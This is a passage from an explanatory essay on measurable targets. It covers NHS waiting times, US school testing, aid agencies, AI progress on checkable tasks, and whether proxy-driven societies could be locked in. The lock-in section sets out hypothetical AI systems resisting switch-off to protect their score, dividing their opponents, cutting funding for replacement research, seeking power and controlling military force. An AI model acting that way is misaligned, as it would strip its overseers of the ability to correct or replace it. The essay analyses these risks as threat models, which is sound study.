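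The government also gave every hospital trust (a body that runs one or more hospitals) a public rating of zero to three stars, which depended heavily on waiting times. Critics called the system "targets and terror". Twelve trusts got no stars in 2001, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Three-star trusts got more freedom to manage themselves.

Scotland and Wales had taken charge of their own health services in 1999, and neither adopted it. Scotland promised a maximum wait of 12 months, but it didn't publish each hospital's results or threaten managers. In Wales, managers believed that missing a target would bring them extra money. Researchers could therefore estimate the effect of the English system with a simple subtraction:

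effect = change in England − change in Scotland

If waits fall by 4 days in England and grow by 9 days in Scotland, the estimated effect is a fall of 13 days. This assumes that waits in the two countries would otherwise have moved together, as they more or less had before 1999.

In England, the longest waits for hospital care fell the most. Propper, Sutton and colleagues found in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2007) that, relative to Scotland, the share of patients waiting more than six months fell by about 20 percent and the share waiting more than a year by about 60 percent. The two governments counted the patients on their waiting lists differently, so the researchers also used hospital discharge records. These records, which neither government used to check the targets, gave much the same result.

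The comparison with Wales supports the same conclusion. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming and shaming*, estimate that the 9-month target cut the number of people waiting 9 to 12 months at a typical English trust by 67 percent. Funding grew at similar rates in the two countries, so money alone is unlikely to explain the difference. They also found signs that hospitals at first reshuffled patients to meet the targets, which made the average wait longer.

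### What happened to other care

A hospital that hurries through its waiting list might neglect other aspects of care. To test this, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland on several things that the waiting-time targets didn't cover.

| | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait exceeded by one patient in ten | 55 days shorter |
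| Non-emergency admissions | 11% more |
| Emergency admissions | No clear change |
| Length of stay in hospital | No clear change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | 2.1 percentage points lower |

Part of the gap in waiting times arose because waits in Scotland grew. Even so, the result was better than the economic models predict. English hospitals treated more people sooner, and Propper and colleagues found no sign that this made other patients worse off.

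Researchers found that hospitals manipulated their waiting lists. A hospital could suspend a patient who wasn't ready for surgery or couldn't come on the date it offered, and the suspended time didn't count toward the waiting-time target. It could also remove a patient from the list. When the share of patients about to exceed the time limit was one percentage point higher, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients in the next quarter, but it also removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more.

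Some of this may have been legitimate updating of the waiting lists, since people die, recover or go elsewhere while they wait. But the death rates cover only patients whom hospitals treated, so they would not count anyone who left the list and never got an operation. They also would not measure the effect of another year spent with a painful hip, as Propper and colleagues more or less acknowledge.

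### Gaming the targets

Bevan and Hood collected much less flattering evidence from inspectors, auditors and surveys. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some of their response times. At some services, the number of recorded responses shot up at eight minutes and then dropped, rather than declining smoothly as it did elsewhere, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded slower journeys as eight-minute ones. Services also disagreed about what counted as a life-threatening emergency. Some put fewer than 10 percent of their calls in that category, and others more than 50 percent.

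Emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Others left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them in time, so those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed, and some put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds. According to official figures for 2004/05, 96 percent of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but in a survey only 77 percent said they had.

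The worst case was at an eye clinic whose hospital had a target for new patients but none for follow-up appointments. The hospital met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

No one audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how common gaming was. The studies they cite found it at 7 to 33 percent of the organisations examined. They concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was real. Propper and colleagues later used discharge records to largely answer this question for hospital waiting lists, but not for ambulances.

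Averages can also hide a disaster at one hospital. Between 2005 and 2009 many patients suffered appallingly at the Mid Staffordshire trust, and the lawyer Robert Francis led an inquiry into why. According to HFMA's *The Francis report*, a summary for health service finance managers, Francis mainly blamed the trust's board for ignoring patients and tolerating poor standards. He thought this was partly because the trust had been allowed to focus on national targets for access to care.

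### A target that distorted care and saved lives

The four-hour target also changed how doctors treated people. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) studied the target in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, using records of emergency visits from 2011 to 2013. During that time, a hospital that missed the target could be fined $300 for each late patient, about twice what it earned from an average patient.

A graph of how long patients stayed has a large spike just before four hours. Gruber and colleagues estimated what the graph would have looked like without the target, and used the difference to estimate how many patients hospitals had hurried through and by how much. For these patients, the target cut the wait by 19 minutes, or 8 percent. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to wards. Many of these admissions seem to have served only to meet the target, since the patients received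 little treatment on the wards.

Deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent among the affected patients, although Goodhart's law might lead one to expect no improvement, or harm. The reduction shrank to 3 percent after a year. Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients for whom the target mainly shortened the wait with groups for whom it mainly changed the chance of admission. The reduction in deaths was associated with the shorter waits.

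The estimate assumes that the patients doctors hurried through were otherwise similar to those they didn't. Gruber and colleagues compared the two groups' recorded characteristics and found no important differences. If they are right, doctors had been underestimating the harm of waiting, and a crude target corrected that mistake. Evidence that people are gaming a target therefore doesn't show that the target does more harm than good.

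### Why the hospital targets worked, and for how long

Propper and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the good results. Nearly everybody, including hospital staff, agreed that waits were too long. The government announced the limits years in advance, which gave hospitals a reason to reorganise instead of looking for a quick fix. The NHS was also getting a lot more money at the time.

The threat to managers' jobs probably mattered too. The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but in 1999/2000 some services still met it for only 40 percent of calls. After it became part of the star ratings, the worst service reached nearly 70 percent. The other UK countries had the same target, but only England built it into a public ranking, as Bevan and Hamblin describe in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (2009).

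England still has a target that 92 percent of patients should start treatment within 18 weeks. The NHS hasn't met it for about ten years, and only around 65 percent of waits are now that short, according to Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*. The Health Foundation, a think tank, expects that on current trends the NHS will treat 92 percent of patients within 35 weeks by 2029. So performance can decline for a decade even when a goal is measurable, voters care about it, and governments have repeatedly promised to meet it.

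### American school tests

Holmstrom and Milgrom used school testing as their main example of how a bonus could draw effort away from unmeasured work. Several American states began rating schools by test scores in the 1990s. In 2002 the No Child Left Behind law required every state to test pupils in reading and maths and to penalise schools whose pupils made too little progress.

In 1996 Chicago began to hold back pupils who failed its tests and to put low-scoring schools on probation. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt suspected that some teachers were changing their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003) they looked for classes whose scores jumped in one year and fell back the next, and for unlikely patterns of answers, such as the same string of correct answers from many pupils who had got easier questions wrong. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least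 4 to 5 percent of elementary school classes each year, and found that it became more common in low-scoring classes after the penalties began.

The city later retested some of the classes under supervision. Scores in the suspicious classes fell sharply. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers mostly kept those gains, so some teachers had evidently raised scores by teaching well.

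*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, examined whether pupils across the country had learned more. It used a national survey test that schools had no reason to coach for, because it carries no penalties for them. Dee and Jacob compared states where the law's rules were new with states that already had similar rules, where the law changed less. By 2007 the law had raised the maths scores of nine- and ten-year-olds by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to above 59 percent of it. They found no similar gain in reading, although schools were under the same pressure to improve in both subjects.

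Maths scores are still only a proxy for what parents hope school will do for a child. David Deming, Sarah Cohodes and colleagues followed Texas pupils into adult life in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016). In the 1990s Texas rated its high schools largely by the share of pupils who passed a state exam, and the required pass rate rose from year to year. A school could therefore risk the lowest rating in one year and be safe in another, which let the researchers compare its pupils across those years.

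Pupils at schools in danger of the lowest rating did better in the exam. They were later more likely to have finished a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25. Pupils at schools within reach of a higher rating gained nothing on average, and the low-scoring pupils among them ended up considerably worse off. They were less likely to go to college and earned less at 25. These schools placed more of their low-scoring pupils in special education, which could exempt them from counting toward the rating.

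This is some of the best evidence available on any of the four cases, because it compares a target with results that no school could manipulate. But it covers only one state in one decade, and degrees and earnings are measures too. They can't show whether the pupils became more curious or wiser.

### Foreign aid

A government that pays for a project abroad can't easily see what is happening there, so it often asks for numbers. The political scientist Dan Honig studied the effect of this in *Navigation by Judgment* (2018). Honig compared agencies that control their staff tightly through targets and reporting with agencies that let staff in the field decide what to do. The data covered more than 14,000 projects by nine agencies, each with a rating of its overall success. Honig also examined pairs of similar projects in Liberia and South Africa, one run by the American aid agency, which relied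 heavily on targets, and the other by the British one, which left more to its staff. (Both governments have since folded these agencies into their foreign ministries.)

Projects of every kind did worse in unstable countries, but the decline was smaller when the agency gave its staff more freedom. The advantage was greatest for work that is hard to check from a distance, such as helping a ministry manage itself. If an agency asks for the number of officials trained, its staff can run courses all year without anyone at the ministry working differently. Someone on site may notice that the officials already know the material and that the obstacle is a minister who ignores them.

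Tight control did as well or better for work such as building a road in a fairly stable country. Anyone can see whether the road is there, and headquarters can use the figures to catch delay or theft.

Honig's ratings come mostly from the agencies themselves or from evaluators they hired, so an agency that favors numbers may also judge success differently. Honig reduced this problem by comparing projects within each agency. Agencies also differ in many ways besides their use of targets, and comparing paired projects only partly accounts for those differences. The evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence from hospitals or Texas schools, but it covers far more kinds of work.

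Honig also explains why agencies use targets even where targets work badly. An agency that fears for its budget wants figures to show legislators, so it asks for them whether or not they suit the work. This gives some support to the claim that measurable goals attract resources, since money that depends on figures will tend to go to projects that can supply them.

### Where targets helped and where they did harm

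People nearly always did more of what the target counted, although reading scores in American schools are an exception. Whether this helped depended first on how close the measure was to something people wanted. Patients benefit directly from a shorter wait, which may even save their lives. Steel is only valuable if somebody can use it, and Soviet customers had little say in whether the steel they got was usable.

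The harm fell mostly on people the target left out. The eye patients who lost their sight needed follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover, and the Texas pupils who lost most were the ones that schools could exempt from the test. Average results can still look good when this happens, because the people harmed are few or missing from the figures. A government that wants to know whether a target is working should therefore look first at the people the institution doesn't have to count.

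Targets also seem to work better when they set a minimum standard than when they reward ever higher scores. The hospital targets limited the longest waits. The Texas rule that helped pupils punished the worst schools, while pressure to reach a higher rating under the same exam did harm. These are only a few cases, but they fit Marklund and colleagues' result about moderate pursuit of a proxy. A school that has escaped the lowest rating can turn to other things, whereas a Soviet factory that fulfilled its plan could expect a higher target.

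The four cases give much weaker support to the claim that people who pursue measurable goals gain a growing share of resources than to the claim that people pursue such goals more effectively. Soviet planners gave heavy industry a large share of the country's investment for decades, as the claim about resources would predict. But the country as a whole fell behind economies that didn't plan by output, and then abandoned the system. Those economies ran largely on profit, which is also measurable, so the Soviet collapse shows that a bad measure can lose to a better one, but not that unmeasured goals win over measured ones.

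## Is AI advancing fastest where results can be checked?

In 2019 Christiano predicted that AI would help more with goals that have quick, countable results than with other goals. By late 2026, AI had improved extremely fast at work that a program can check. It had also improved fast at some work that only people can judge, so it is hard to say how much automatic checking contributed to the progress.

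### How training on checked answers works

Developers can train an AI to do sums by having a program compare each answer with the right one. This method is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which an AI tries things and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Sums don't require a reward model or a rubric, but developers need one or the other to train an AI to write essays.

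In a common version, the developer gives the AI a problem with a known answer and has it write eight solutions. A program gives 1 point to each solution that reaches the right answer and 0 to the others. Training then adjusts the AI according to how each solution compares with the average:

adjustment = points − average points

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right solution gets an adjustment of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, so the AI becomes more likely to reason as it did in the right ones. If all eight are wrong, every adjustment is zero and the AI learns nothing from the problem.

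An AI therefore has to succeed occasionally before it can improve, and fast checking helps because it allows more attempts. If the AI solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, eight attempts will include a success less than 1 percent of the time, but 1,000 attempts will include one about 63 percent of the time. A program that takes a second per solution can check 1,000 of them in 17 minutes, while a teacher who takes ten minutes per solution would need about a month of full-time work.

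The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), says the question is whether an AI can practise a task. To practise, it must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and be rewarded for the good ones.

The AI can learn from which attempts succeeded, so it needs a check at the end of each attempt but no running score. The tools therefore suit mathematics and much of programming as well as widgets. They don't suit everything that people can verify, because no developer can wait thirty years to reward an AI for keeping a patient alive.

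### Wei's proposal

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also predicted that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

Checking is often much easier than doing. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei's example is a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but researchers would need years to test.

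Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on. The table applies them to two examples.

| Condition | Competition maths problem | Ten-year plan for a school |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | No |
| Checking a solution takes seconds | Yes, with an answer key | No, it takes ten years |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes | No, the school can try only one plan |
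| The check closely tracks quality | Mostly, though bad reasoning can reach a right answer | No, exam results miss a lot |
| Solutions can be ranked from better to worse | No, each is right or wrong | Roughly |

The maths problem fails the last condition, but Wei points out that developers can get round this by averaging over many problems.

His main evidence is that most *benchmarks*, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems, are easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. But he says a benchmark that failed any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so benchmark results alone can't show that AI advances faster on tasks that are easy to check.

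People can also make a task easier to check by writing an answer key, or a thorough set of tests for a program. They do the hard part of the checking once, and each later check takes little effort. The tests reflect their author's idea of what matters, so an AI that passes all of them has satisfied one person's partial description of a good program. Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system.

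### From 5 percent to 98 percent in mathematics

The clearest case of fast progress on checkable work is FrontierMath, a set of unpublished math problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, first appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them by doing a few weeks of research and condensing the result into one question, according to henry's article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The AI submits a short program that returns its answer, and the answer scores either 1 or 0 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026).

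| AI model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Revised |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Revised |

The first score is approximate. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, put the best model at 6.3 percent five days after the launch, when most leading models scored zero. The last score is OpenAI's own figure for its model and corresponds to 40 correct answers out of the 41 unpublished problems that remained after the revision.

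The scores in the table aren't fully comparable. In November 2025 Epoch let models read and write ten times as much text on each problem, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, so some earlier models may have lost points for right answers. The revision can't explain most of the rise, though. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of 48 problems. Even if it would have solved all 12 corrected problems and had failed all 7 removed ones, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73 percent, on the revised test.

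A program that checks only the final answer can also reward poor mathematics. When the test came out, models had solved just three Tier 4 problems, and had done so by relying on correct assumptions that they hadn't properly justified. The mathematician Jay Pantone wrote the last problem to be solved. He told Epoch that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

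A task can be hard for AI even when its results are easy to check. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and required a full proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check is about as strict and easy to run as any could be. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. AI has solved other well-known open problems, so 3 percent is probably not its limit. But a low score is what one would expect from the training method, because an AI has almost nothing to learn from if it hardly ever succeeds.

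### Does checking explain OpenAI's uneven results?

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which describes how its researchers use AI *agents*, systems that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents needed no human help in an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

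Ease of checking doesn't clearly explain this spread, and someone who hadn't seen the results could easily have used it to predict the opposite order. Serving code is easy to test, because engineers can measure whether it returns the right output, how fast it runs and what it costs. A training run produces a constant stream of numbers for an agent to watch, but when the agent reports that the run is fine, it may take days to find out that the agent missed something.

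Other explanations seem at least as good. If most training runs go smoothly, an agent that reports no problem will usually be right. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, and some faults may appear only when many people use it at once. Task length also matters. In October, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. To find out whether checking matters here, OpenAI would need people to rate how easy each kind of task is to check before seeing the success rates.

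Both October figures were much higher than in March, when they were 23 and 13 percent. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. A researcher who learns that agents are bad at serving code may stop giving them the hardest parts, which would raise the success rate even if the agents were no better.

Some evidence from less clearly defined research suggests that AI is advancing faster where results can be checked. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a paper in which leading agents did poorly when they had to decide for themselves what to investigate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's report criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed.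 But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas. If the researchers are right, agents have begun to contribute to the part of research that is hardest to score.

### Freelance work that people judge

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. People judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the best score in November 2026 was 41.3 percent, by Claude Fable 5.2.

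This freelance score rose by nearly 39 percentage points in 13 months, when it should have barely moved if AI improved only where a program can check the answer. Mathematics still looks much faster, since the score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by about 93 points in 14 months. But timing may explain part of the difference. The mathematics score went from about 5 percent to 38 percent within 11 months, not far from the pace of the freelance score, and rose most steeply after that. The freelance score may speed up too, or it may stall. A year of data is too little to tell, and the two tests also started at different levels of difficulty.

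GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 and, according to Anthropic's table, about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index. But comparing percentages from different tests means little. Even on a single set of puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent depending on the software through which it took the test, EconoTimes reported in October 2026.

The freelance projects are also very different from wisdom or friendship, because a judge can compare an architect's drawings with an AI's and choose between them in an afternoon. Like Christiano's example of whether Bob votes for Alice, the projects are hard for a program to check but fairly easy for a person. The rise is good evidence against a version of the claim in which AI can work only toward goals that a program can score. It is much weaker evidence about goals whose results take decades to appear.

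The evidence is thinnest for those goals. Ye and Benton's small model greatly improved its short stories, but another AI judged them. A test of advice, strategy or care can record what experts think of an answer when they read it. No test run in 2026 can show whether AI gives better career advice than it did in 2025, because the people advised haven't yet had those careers. Published scores would look much the same whether AI was making fast progress on these goals or none.

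### More code, and a little more software

Code that passes its tests isn't necessarily useful to anyone. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked the effects of AI from the writing of code to its use. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Suppose a group of programmers used to produce 10 releases from 1,000 units of coding activity. At the top of the range, they would now produce 13 releases from 2,800 units, or about 215 units per release instead of 100. Some of the extra code may be for experiments and personal tools that nobody meant to release. Some may be waiting for people to decide what to build, review the work and fix errors. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes this kind of delay in eight scientific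 projects, where agents updated old programs quickly and much of the remaining work was verifying the results.

This design is strong because it compares an easy count with counts that are closer to what users want. But downloads are also a proxy. A release that fixes a security flaw helps existing users but may not attract new ones. Users also have limited time, so a thousand better programs might compete for the same number of downloads. The study gives good reason to doubt that software became 180 percent more valuable, though it can't show that the extra code was worthless.

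*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Output was measured in *pull requests*, which are sets of proposed changes that developers submit for others to review. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid didn't rise.

This result is better than Campbell's law would suggest for a count that managers had made a target. If developers had met the target by submitting broken code, the firm would probably have had to undo more changes. But developers can also meet it by splitting one change into two or by making small, harmless changes of little value, and nobody reverts those. Reviewers with twice as much to read may also miss more problems. The study shows that a firm can double this kind of output without an obvious rise in failures. To learn whether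 its customers got twice as much, or anything extra, one would need a measure that the order didn't cover.

Other figures measure even less of what matters. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI text in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as much. Lawyers are presumably getting something from it, and use of OpenAI's agent grew fastest outside software development, so people evidently want agents for work that is harder to test than code. But the amount of text lawyers generate doesn't show whether their contracts are better.

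### Money, data and interest

Mathematics and code differ from other work in ways besides being easy to check. AI companies employ many programmers, who notice at once when a coding tool is bad. Programmers have also put enormous amounts of code online, along with the history of its corrections, while few people publish records of how they comforted a friend. Better code also helps a company build its next model. An AI company might therefore have put programming first even if code were hard to check.

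OpenAI showed its interest in mathematics by paying for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI also had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have inflated the scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But since OpenAI paid for the test, it probably also put effort into doing well on it.

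Differences between companies' models suggest that such choices matter. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 for mathematics, the highest of any model at the time, and 164 for software engineering, below the 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Results in both fields are easy to check, so ease of checking alone can't explain why different companies led in each, though it could explain why every leading company is strong in both.

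These other causes may partly be effects of checking. A company may spend heavily on mathematics because it can see that the spending works, in which case an analysis that holds spending constant will hide some of what checking does. An analysis of where AI is taking society should count the money that checkable work attracts, since that is how measurable goals would gain resources. Holding spending constant makes sense when the question is whether AI could become good at unmeasured work if a government or a charity paid for it.

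### A comparison that would isolate checking

Developers could separate the effect of checking from other factors by running an experiment on one kind of work. They might take 1,000 programming tasks, choose 500 at random and write thorough tests for them. They would train one copy of a model on those 500 using the tests, and another copy on the other 500 using only people's opinions. Experts who didn't know which copy was which would then judge whether each copy's programs for new tasks were useful, not just whether they ran.

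effect of checking = gain with tests − gain with opinions

Both copies would start from the same model and do the same kind of work, so neither data nor the company's interest could explain the difference. The developers should run the experiment twice, once with the same number of attempts for each copy and once with the same budget. Suppose training with tests gained 22 points and training with opinions gained 20 when attempts were equal, but 35 and 20 when budgets were equal. Most of the advantage would then come from tests being cheap, and a society could decide to spend more on judges for unmeasured work. If training with tests were far ahead even with equal attempts, money would help much less.

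METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has done something close to the judging half of this experiment. It gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, then judged the code both by automatic tests and by whether people could use it as it was. The code often worked but couldn't be used without changes, because it lacked good tests of its own or was badly formatted or written. The agents date from early 2025, and agents have improved enormously since. METR also compared two ways of scoring work, not two ways of training, so the result shows that automatic tests can overstate the quality of an agent's work, but not that training on such tests caused its weaknesses.

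Researchers could also look for fields where results became checkable at a known date. For example, once mathematicians translate a branch of their subject into Lean, a computer can check proofs in it, but not yet in similar branches that haven't been translated. If AI then improved faster in the translated branch than in the others, much as waits fell in England but not in Scotland, that would be strong evidence for Wei's rule, at least within mathematics.

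## Could a society that took this course turn back?

If a city's police hide crime to improve their figures, a later council can replace them. Measurable goals will set a society's long-run direction only if people can no longer make such corrections. A state of society that nobody can reverse in practice is called *lock-in*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls people permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way of ever getting it back.

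### Five mechanisms of lock-in

Christiano's 2019 essay barely explains why people couldn't undo the damage once they noticed it. Clarke (2020) suggested five mechanisms that could prevent them from doing so in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*. Suppose councillors in the city with the AI police planner begin to distrust the planner and want to switch it off.

The first obstacle is short-term incentives. A police chief who gives up the system will probably report more crime next year than neighbouring cities, and may lose their job. Every chief therefore keeps it, even if all the cities would be better off without it. The second obstacle is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from the system influence its regulators. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying while the American government was considering new rules in 2019.

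It may also be unclear whether anything is wrong. The system's defenders can point to falling crime and contented residents, while its critics have only a feeling that life is getting worse. Dependency is another obstacle. After twenty years the city may have nobody left who can plan police work, because it stopped training people to do it. Clarke compares this to electricity. If researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would try to modify the grid or disprove the research, but they would almost certainly not give up electricity.

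Finally, the system may oppose the change to protect its score. A narrow system that the city scores on daily complaints might give better protection to people who don't complain. A more general one could divide its opponents by drawing their attention to other issues, or cut funding for research on a replacement.

Clarke thinks the first three mechanisms delay a remedy and make it less likely, while dependency and opposition could make the problem permanent. Rohin Shah also expected these two to matter most. But he questioned one of Clarke's examples of short-term incentives, in which American police departments keep using prediction software that is biased against people of colour. Shah wasn't sure that people who had considered the long-term effects would prefer to go without the software and have higher crime, higher costs and only human bias. Clarke conceded the point, but added that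 those people should also consider whether using the software now would make its successors harder to remove.

### Earlier cases

Climate change illustrates the first three mechanisms. Power companies that burned fossil fuels undercut those that didn't, oil companies lobbied against regulation, and scientists didn't reach a consensus until the 1990s. Some of the damage is now irreversible, but for physical reasons rather than because machines or institutions resist reform.

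Farming lasted for a different reason. Some researchers think early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, because crowding spread disease and a few starchy crops replaced a varied diet. But farming communities had more people and drove hunter-gatherers off the land. After some generations, the farmers had too many people to feed by hunting and gathering, and had probably forgotten how to do it well. If this is right, competition and dependence on farming kept people in a worse way of life for thousands of years, though nobody planned it.

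Clarke thinks the closest precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Their early contact with the British was mostly peaceful, and they traded land for metal tools and guns. A tribe could hardly refuse to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. In 1840 about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 percent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once the British were strong enough, they broke agreements about land use, fought the Māori, and confiscated more land under an 1863 law.

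This resembles Christiano's story in several ways. The trade made sense for each tribe and at first made the Māori richer. By the time the two sides' interests had clearly diverged, the British were too powerful to remove. But the guns did protect the tribes that bought them, so the Māori bargained away their influence rather than being misled by a bad measure. The British also arrived with their own government, army and aims, whereas people build AI systems and choose which ones to keep. The last part of the analogy therefore holds only if those systems acquire aims of their own.

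The Māori later regained some of what they had lost. Their population fell to about 42,000 in 1896 but is now close to 900,000. In 1998 the government apologised to Ngāi Tahu, the tribe whose land it had bought in 1848, and agreed to pay them NZ$170 million. The settlement covered a small fraction of their losses and came 150 years after the purchase. Ngāi Tahu won it partly because they could vote and bring claims under the laws of the state that had wronged them. People who had lost control to machines might have no such institutions.

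### Would the machines have to seek power?

The LessWrong commenter Mau objected that none of the five mechanisms leads to a permanent catastrophe unless the AI systems seek power. An AI seeks power if it tries to gain or keep control over people or resources, usually because control helps it reach some other goal. If Mau is right, Christiano's story is a version of the familiar danger that machines take over, rather than a separate danger.

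Mau saw no reason short-term incentives or ambiguity should be much harder to overcome in a few hundred years than now. Regulatory capture is a problem of companies with bad values, and intent alignment wouldn't solve it. Dependency might make AI impossible to give up, but people who depend on a machine can still repair it. The fifth mechanism, opposition by the machines, is itself a form of power-seeking.

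Christiano largely agreed. In a later comment he called misaligned power-seeking "the main way the problem is locked in". Without such power-seeking, he thought, a bias towards measurable goals would lead society to miss a chance to use AI for things like better government. He compared this to the failings of the education system.

Farming lasted for thousands of years without any machine to defend it, so it looks like a counterexample. But people gradually improved it, and most people in rich countries now live longer than either early farmers or hunter-gatherers did. So farming also fits Mau's view that people can repair what they can't give up.

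Mau's argument is less reassuring about society's direction than about AI. If a company's owners block reform for a century, it matters little to everyone else that the AI systems followed instructions. Mau sets this case aside because it isn't a failure of intent alignment, but someone who fears a society devoted to profit can't ignore it. It would still be a political problem, though, and people have sometimes solved political problems.

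### Could a society stay halfway?

Carl Shulman expected any halfway outcome to be unstable, but he could imagine one exception. If several powers were evenly matched, AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI systems, and both kinds of country might survive.

Shulman also thought Christiano had given readers the impression that no robot armies were involved, when the story ends with machines controlling military force. Christiano agreed, but expected people to lose control before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail. He worried that talk of armies would make readers think unity was a solution, when it would only buy time. Shulman later called the halfway state unstable, and Christiano didn't reply to that remark.

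Another commenter argued that if people ask a somewhat misaligned AI to improve its own alignment, it may aim at the wrong thing there too. The plan works if people can check the AI's proposals, but in that case they could probably supervise the AI fairly easily anyway. Shulman's hope that AI will help to align AI therefore depends on alignment research being easier to check than the rest of what AI does. Some of it probably is, because researchers can run experiments on AI systems that nobody could run on a city.

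### How YouTube changed its measure

Mau's example of a machine that people repaired was YouTube's recommendation system, which chooses videos for each viewer. Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who ran the system, described its history in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). The company at first relied heavily on clicks, but people often clicked on a video with a misleading title and then left. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people watched for longer. Views immediately fell by 20 percent, but the company kept the change.

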